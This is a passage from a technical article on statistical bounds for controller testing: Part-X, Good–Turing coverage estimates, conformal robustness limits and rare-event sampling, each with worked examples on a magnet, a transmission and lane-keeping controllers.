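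The two methods agree at 2,300 feet, where violations are common enough to check the estimate. At 2,338.5 feet, neither found a violation. The simple formula gives an upper bound of 0.0012% after 250,000 random tests without a violation, so Part-X's bound of 0.00088% is only slightly tighter. At 2,350 feet, Part-X's bound is about 250 times tighter than the formula's, and that gain comes entirely from the model. The lowest robustness in any test was 11.6 feet, and the model assumes that robustness doesn't fall from that value to below zero between neighbouring inputs.

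### How far to trust the Part-X bounds

Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on the volume that Part-X misclassifies. The proof assumes that the robustness is bounded and smooth within each of a collection of subregions, that the tester knows the Gaussian process's settings (such as how quickly correlation falls with distance), and that the first model in each region passes a validation check. In practice, Part-X must estimate these settings from data.

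The proven guarantee is also weak for small samples. The chance that it fails in one region is at most

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/q)+\ln(1/\alpha)+2\ln n+1}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of tests in the region, *q* is the probability of violation under the model and α is a chosen significance level. With 40 tests, *q* = 0.5 and α = 0.05, δ is 0.30. The proof multiplies the success probabilities of the regions, so ten such regions give a joint guarantee of only 0.70¹⁰, or about 3%.

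The intervals in the results are based on how much the estimate varies between repeated runs, not on this theorem, so they can't reveal an error that all the runs share. On one two-dimensional test function, Part-X estimated a violating area of 17.65 with a standard error below 0.0001, while 150,000 random points gave 17.03, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

The competition provides a tougher check of Part-X. Khandait and colleagues report its results without a detailed analysis, but comparing them with the random tests shows where they are reliable. The table below gives intervals for the violation volume, and its last column presents the random-test results in the same format.

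| System and requirement | Controller | Format | Runs where Part-X found a violation, out of 10 | 95% interval, Part-X | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, ordinary tolerance | neural | three segments | 10 | 0 to 13.6% | about 0.36% |
| Magnet, ordinary tolerance | neural | free | 10 | 48% to 88% | about 2.6% |
| Steam condenser, pressure | neural | 20 segments | 0 | 0 to 0.0027% | none in 15,000 |
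| Transmission, second gear | conventional | fixed | 10 | 0 to 0 | about 1.3% |
| Five cars, distance between the last two | conventional | 20 segments | 0 | 0 to 0 | none in 15,000 |

The first interval contains the random estimate but is very wide. The second is hard to believe, even allowing for different signal shapes. If half of all inputs violated the requirement, Part-X should have found a violation within about two simulations, but it needed 15 on average.

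Part-X's upper bound of zero for the transmission is plainly wrong, because Part-X itself found violations in all ten runs and random testing found one every 74 simulations. The requirement is that the car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness probably jumps between neighbouring inputs, which is difficult for a smooth model to represent. The upper bound for the five-car requirement is also zero, although the tool CRLFal found violations of that requirement in eight of its ten runs.

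The condenser row matters most for neural controllers because no tool in the competition found a violation there. Part-X's upper bound is about seven times lower than the 0.02% from random testing, but it comes from at most 2,000 simulations per run in a 20-dimensional space, where any suite of that size leaves large gaps. The 0.02% is the more cautious figure to quote because it does not depend on assumptions about behaviour in those gaps. Khandait and colleagues give no Part-X result for the magnet's looser tolerance, where a reliable bound would have been most interesting.

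### Good–Turing: the chance of seeing something new

The methods so far estimate the probability of a violation. A tester who counts coverage units can also estimate the probability that the next test will reach a new one. *STADS* (2018), whose name stands for software testing as discovery of species, borrows the method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. I. J. Good credited the underlying estimator to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. If *f*₁ is the number of units that exactly one test reached, the estimate after *n* tests is

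$$\hat U(n) = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a tester runs ten random tests on the magnet and sorts them by their slowest recovery.

| Slowest recovery | Tests |
|---|---|
| None needed | 1 |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 0 |
| 0.5–1 second | 5 |
| 1–1.5 seconds | 3 |
| 1.5–2 seconds | 1 |
| Violation | 0 |

Two of the ten tests are each the only test in their class, so the estimated chance that the eleventh test falls in a new class is 2/10, or 20%. The estimate comes from supposing that each of the ten tests in turn had come last. Only those two would have revealed a new class, because each of the others shares its class with another test.

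A test can also reach several units, such as several locations of an automaton. The formula then estimates the expected number of new units the next test will reach, and the chance of reaching at least one can't be higher than that expected number.

*STADS* points out that the estimate also gives an upper bound on the risk of an undiscovered error. If no test has violated the requirement, a violation would be something new, so its probability can't exceed the probability of finding anything new. In the example, the 20% covers both unseen classes. With 1,500 tests and three classes seen exactly once, the estimate would be 0.2%, which happens to match the zero-failure bound.

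Unlike the zero-failure bound, *f*₁/*n* is an estimate without a safety margin. If the tester uses only the classes "pass" and "violation", 1,500 passes leave no class with exactly one test, so the estimate is zero, while the zero-failure bound is still 0.2%. Dividing the tests into finer classes usually leaves more classes with a single test, which gives a more cautious estimate. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) derives the estimator's worst mean-squared error for a given number of samples and classes, which indicates how large a margin a tester might need.

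Related estimators can estimate the denominator of a coverage score when it is unknown. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of predicting how many mutants the tests could eventually kill. A common estimator, introduced by the statistician Anne Chao, adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of units already reached, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of units that exactly one and exactly two tests reached. If 200 tests reach 31 of 40 units, with six reached once and four reached twice, the estimated total is 31 + 36/8 = 35.5. The suite has then covered about 87% of the units that random testing seems able to reach, whereas the raw score is 78%. The remaining four or five of the 40 units may be infeasible, or too rare for random tests to reach.

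Random tests of the aircraft elevator missed at least a hundred reachable automaton locations. A Good–Turing estimate from those tests would probably have put the chance of the next random test reaching a new location close to zero. That would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the missed locations existed.

### Conformal bounds on robustness

Conformal prediction gives a limit on the robustness of the next test. It makes no assumption about smoothness, only that the new test comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Qin and colleagues state the basic rule for *k* independent scores. Sort them in increasing order and take the one at position

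$$\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

The next score is no larger than this value with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule applies to robustness if the score is the negative of the robustness. With 99 random tests and δ = 0.05, the position is 95, which corresponds to the fifth-lowest robustness. If that robustness is 0.012, the tester can report 0.012 as a 95% lower limit on the robustness of the next run.

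The rule works because the new test is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 1,500 tests, the chance that it ranks below all the others is 1 in 1,501, or 0.07%. This conformal probability is lower than the zero-failure bound of 0.2% because it is an average over all the sets of 1,500 tests that the tester might have drawn, including unlucky ones, whereas the zero-failure bound limits *p* with 95% confidence.

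A surrogate, a fast model that predicts robustness, can make the limits specific to each input. The tester fits it to some of the tests and measures its errors on the others. If 95% of those errors are below 0.012, a prediction of 0.030 becomes the interval from 0.018 to 0.042. Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier partitioning method that classifies regions with conformal intervals of this kind instead of Gaussian processes. The intervals are valid for randomly drawn inputs, but the guarantee does not hold for an input found by searching for the lowest prediction, because such a search tends to select inputs where the surrogate is wrong.

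Conformal bounds can also account for an imperfect simulator. Suppose that simulated robustness is at least *c* with probability 1 − δ₁, and that real and simulated traces stay within a distance ε of each other with probability 1 − δ₂. Qin and colleagues prove that real robustness is then at least *c* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. For the magnet, a simulated margin of 0.025 and a distance of 0.010 give a lower bound of 0.015 on real robustness. Estimating ε requires paired runs of both systems, but far fewer than repeating the whole test campaign on the real equipment would.

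They tried this on two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one controller standing in for the simulator and the other for the real system. The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre during a left turn. The theorem held in the experiment, but the 95% limit on the distance between the controllers' traces was 1.88, which was too large to certify the second controller. Each run started up to 1 away from the centre, so the first controller's 95% robustness limit was at most about 1.30, and subtracting 1.88 gives a negative number. Certifying the second controller would have been a mistake, because their estimate of average robustness in the worst runs was 0.31 for the first controller and −0.88 for the second.

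Qin and colleagues also offer a version for unknown inputs, which bounds the distance for the worst input instead of a random one. It tests a grid of inputs and adds an allowance for how quickly the distance can change between grid points. They estimate that rate from randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Random pairs could easily miss a small region where a neural controller's commands change abruptly, so the allowance might be too small for that region.

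*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) moves the calculation from testing to operation. A monitor predicts the next stretch of the trajectory, puts conformal limits around it and computes the lowest robustness of any trajectory within them. If that value is negative, a safety override takes over. The limits can be widened to allow for conditions that differ from the calibration data by up to a stated amount. The method protects against some behaviour that the tests missed, but it doesn't measure how much they missed.

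### Sampling rare violations

When violations are rarer than about one in 10,000, a few thousand random tests usually contain none. Rare-event methods generate violations more often than random testing does, then correct the estimated violation rate for the oversampling.

Importance sampling draws tests more often from suspicious regions. If π is the density of the original distribution and *g* the density that the tester used, each violation counts with weight π/*g*:

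$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ violates}\}\,\frac{\pi(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the tester suspects that large downward jumps, which make up 5% of the input space, are dangerous for the magnet. Half of the 1,500 tests come from that region and the rest from the whole space, so the region gets 10.5 times as many tests as it would if all of them came from the whole space. If the magnet's violations occupy 0.04% of the space and all lie in the region, the tester should see about six violations instead of 0.6. Six violations give an estimate of 6/(10.5 × 1,500), or 0.038% of the space.

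If the suspicion is wrong, the estimate gets worse. Inputs outside the region now appear half as often, so each violation there has a weight of 2. Most suites would contain none of these violations and give an estimate of zero, while a suite with just one would give 0.13%. An ordinary falsification run can't simply be reweighted this way, because the optimiser usually doesn't record the probability of choosing each test.

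Multilevel splitting uses robustness to approach the violations in stages. The tester runs 1,000 random tests, keeps the 100 with the lowest robustness and notes the highest robustness among them as the first level. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 inputs to produce 900 new tests, accepting a change only if the robustness stays below the level. Repeating this twice more leaves 1,000 tests from the thousandth of the input space with the lowest robustness. If 40% of them violate the requirement, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. This takes at least 3,700 simulations. The same number of plain random tests would contain one or two violations, which is too few for a useful estimate.

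Splitting depends on robustness decreasing gradually as inputs approach a violation. If a violating region is surrounded by inputs with high robustness, the first selection will probably discard everything near it. The estimate will then be too low but look precise. A neural controller could produce such a region wherever its commands change abruptly, so it makes sense to keep some purely random tests as a check.

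### A low probability of violation can hide an untested requirement

All these estimates count a vacuous pass as a pass. That is correct for the violation probability, but the estimate may reflect how rarely the trigger occurs rather than how well the controller responds.

| Method | What it estimates or limits | What it leaves open about the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | probability that a random test violates it | whether the trigger ever occurred |
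| Part-X | violation volume, and where it lies | whether a satisfying region contains only vacuous passes |
| Good–Turing | chance that the next test reaches a new unit | everything the chosen units don't distinguish |
| Conformal bound | robustness of the next random test | which part of the formula set the robustness |
| Rare-event sampling | very small violation probabilities | ways to fail that the sampling never approached |

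A tester can narrow the gap by computing a separate bound for each coverage unit. Suppose 1,500 random tests of the magnet all pass, but the magnet leaves the band in only 30 of them because the references come from the logs of a quiet machine. The bound for all runs is 0.2%. Those 30 tests are a random sample of the runs in which the magnet leaves the band, so the bound for such runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. On this evidence, the controller could fail to settle in almost one in ten of those runs.

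Coverage criteria usually require only one test per unit. If a single random test reached a unit and passed, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability of violation there. It takes 59 passing tests to reduce that bound to 5%, and 299 to reduce it to 1%.
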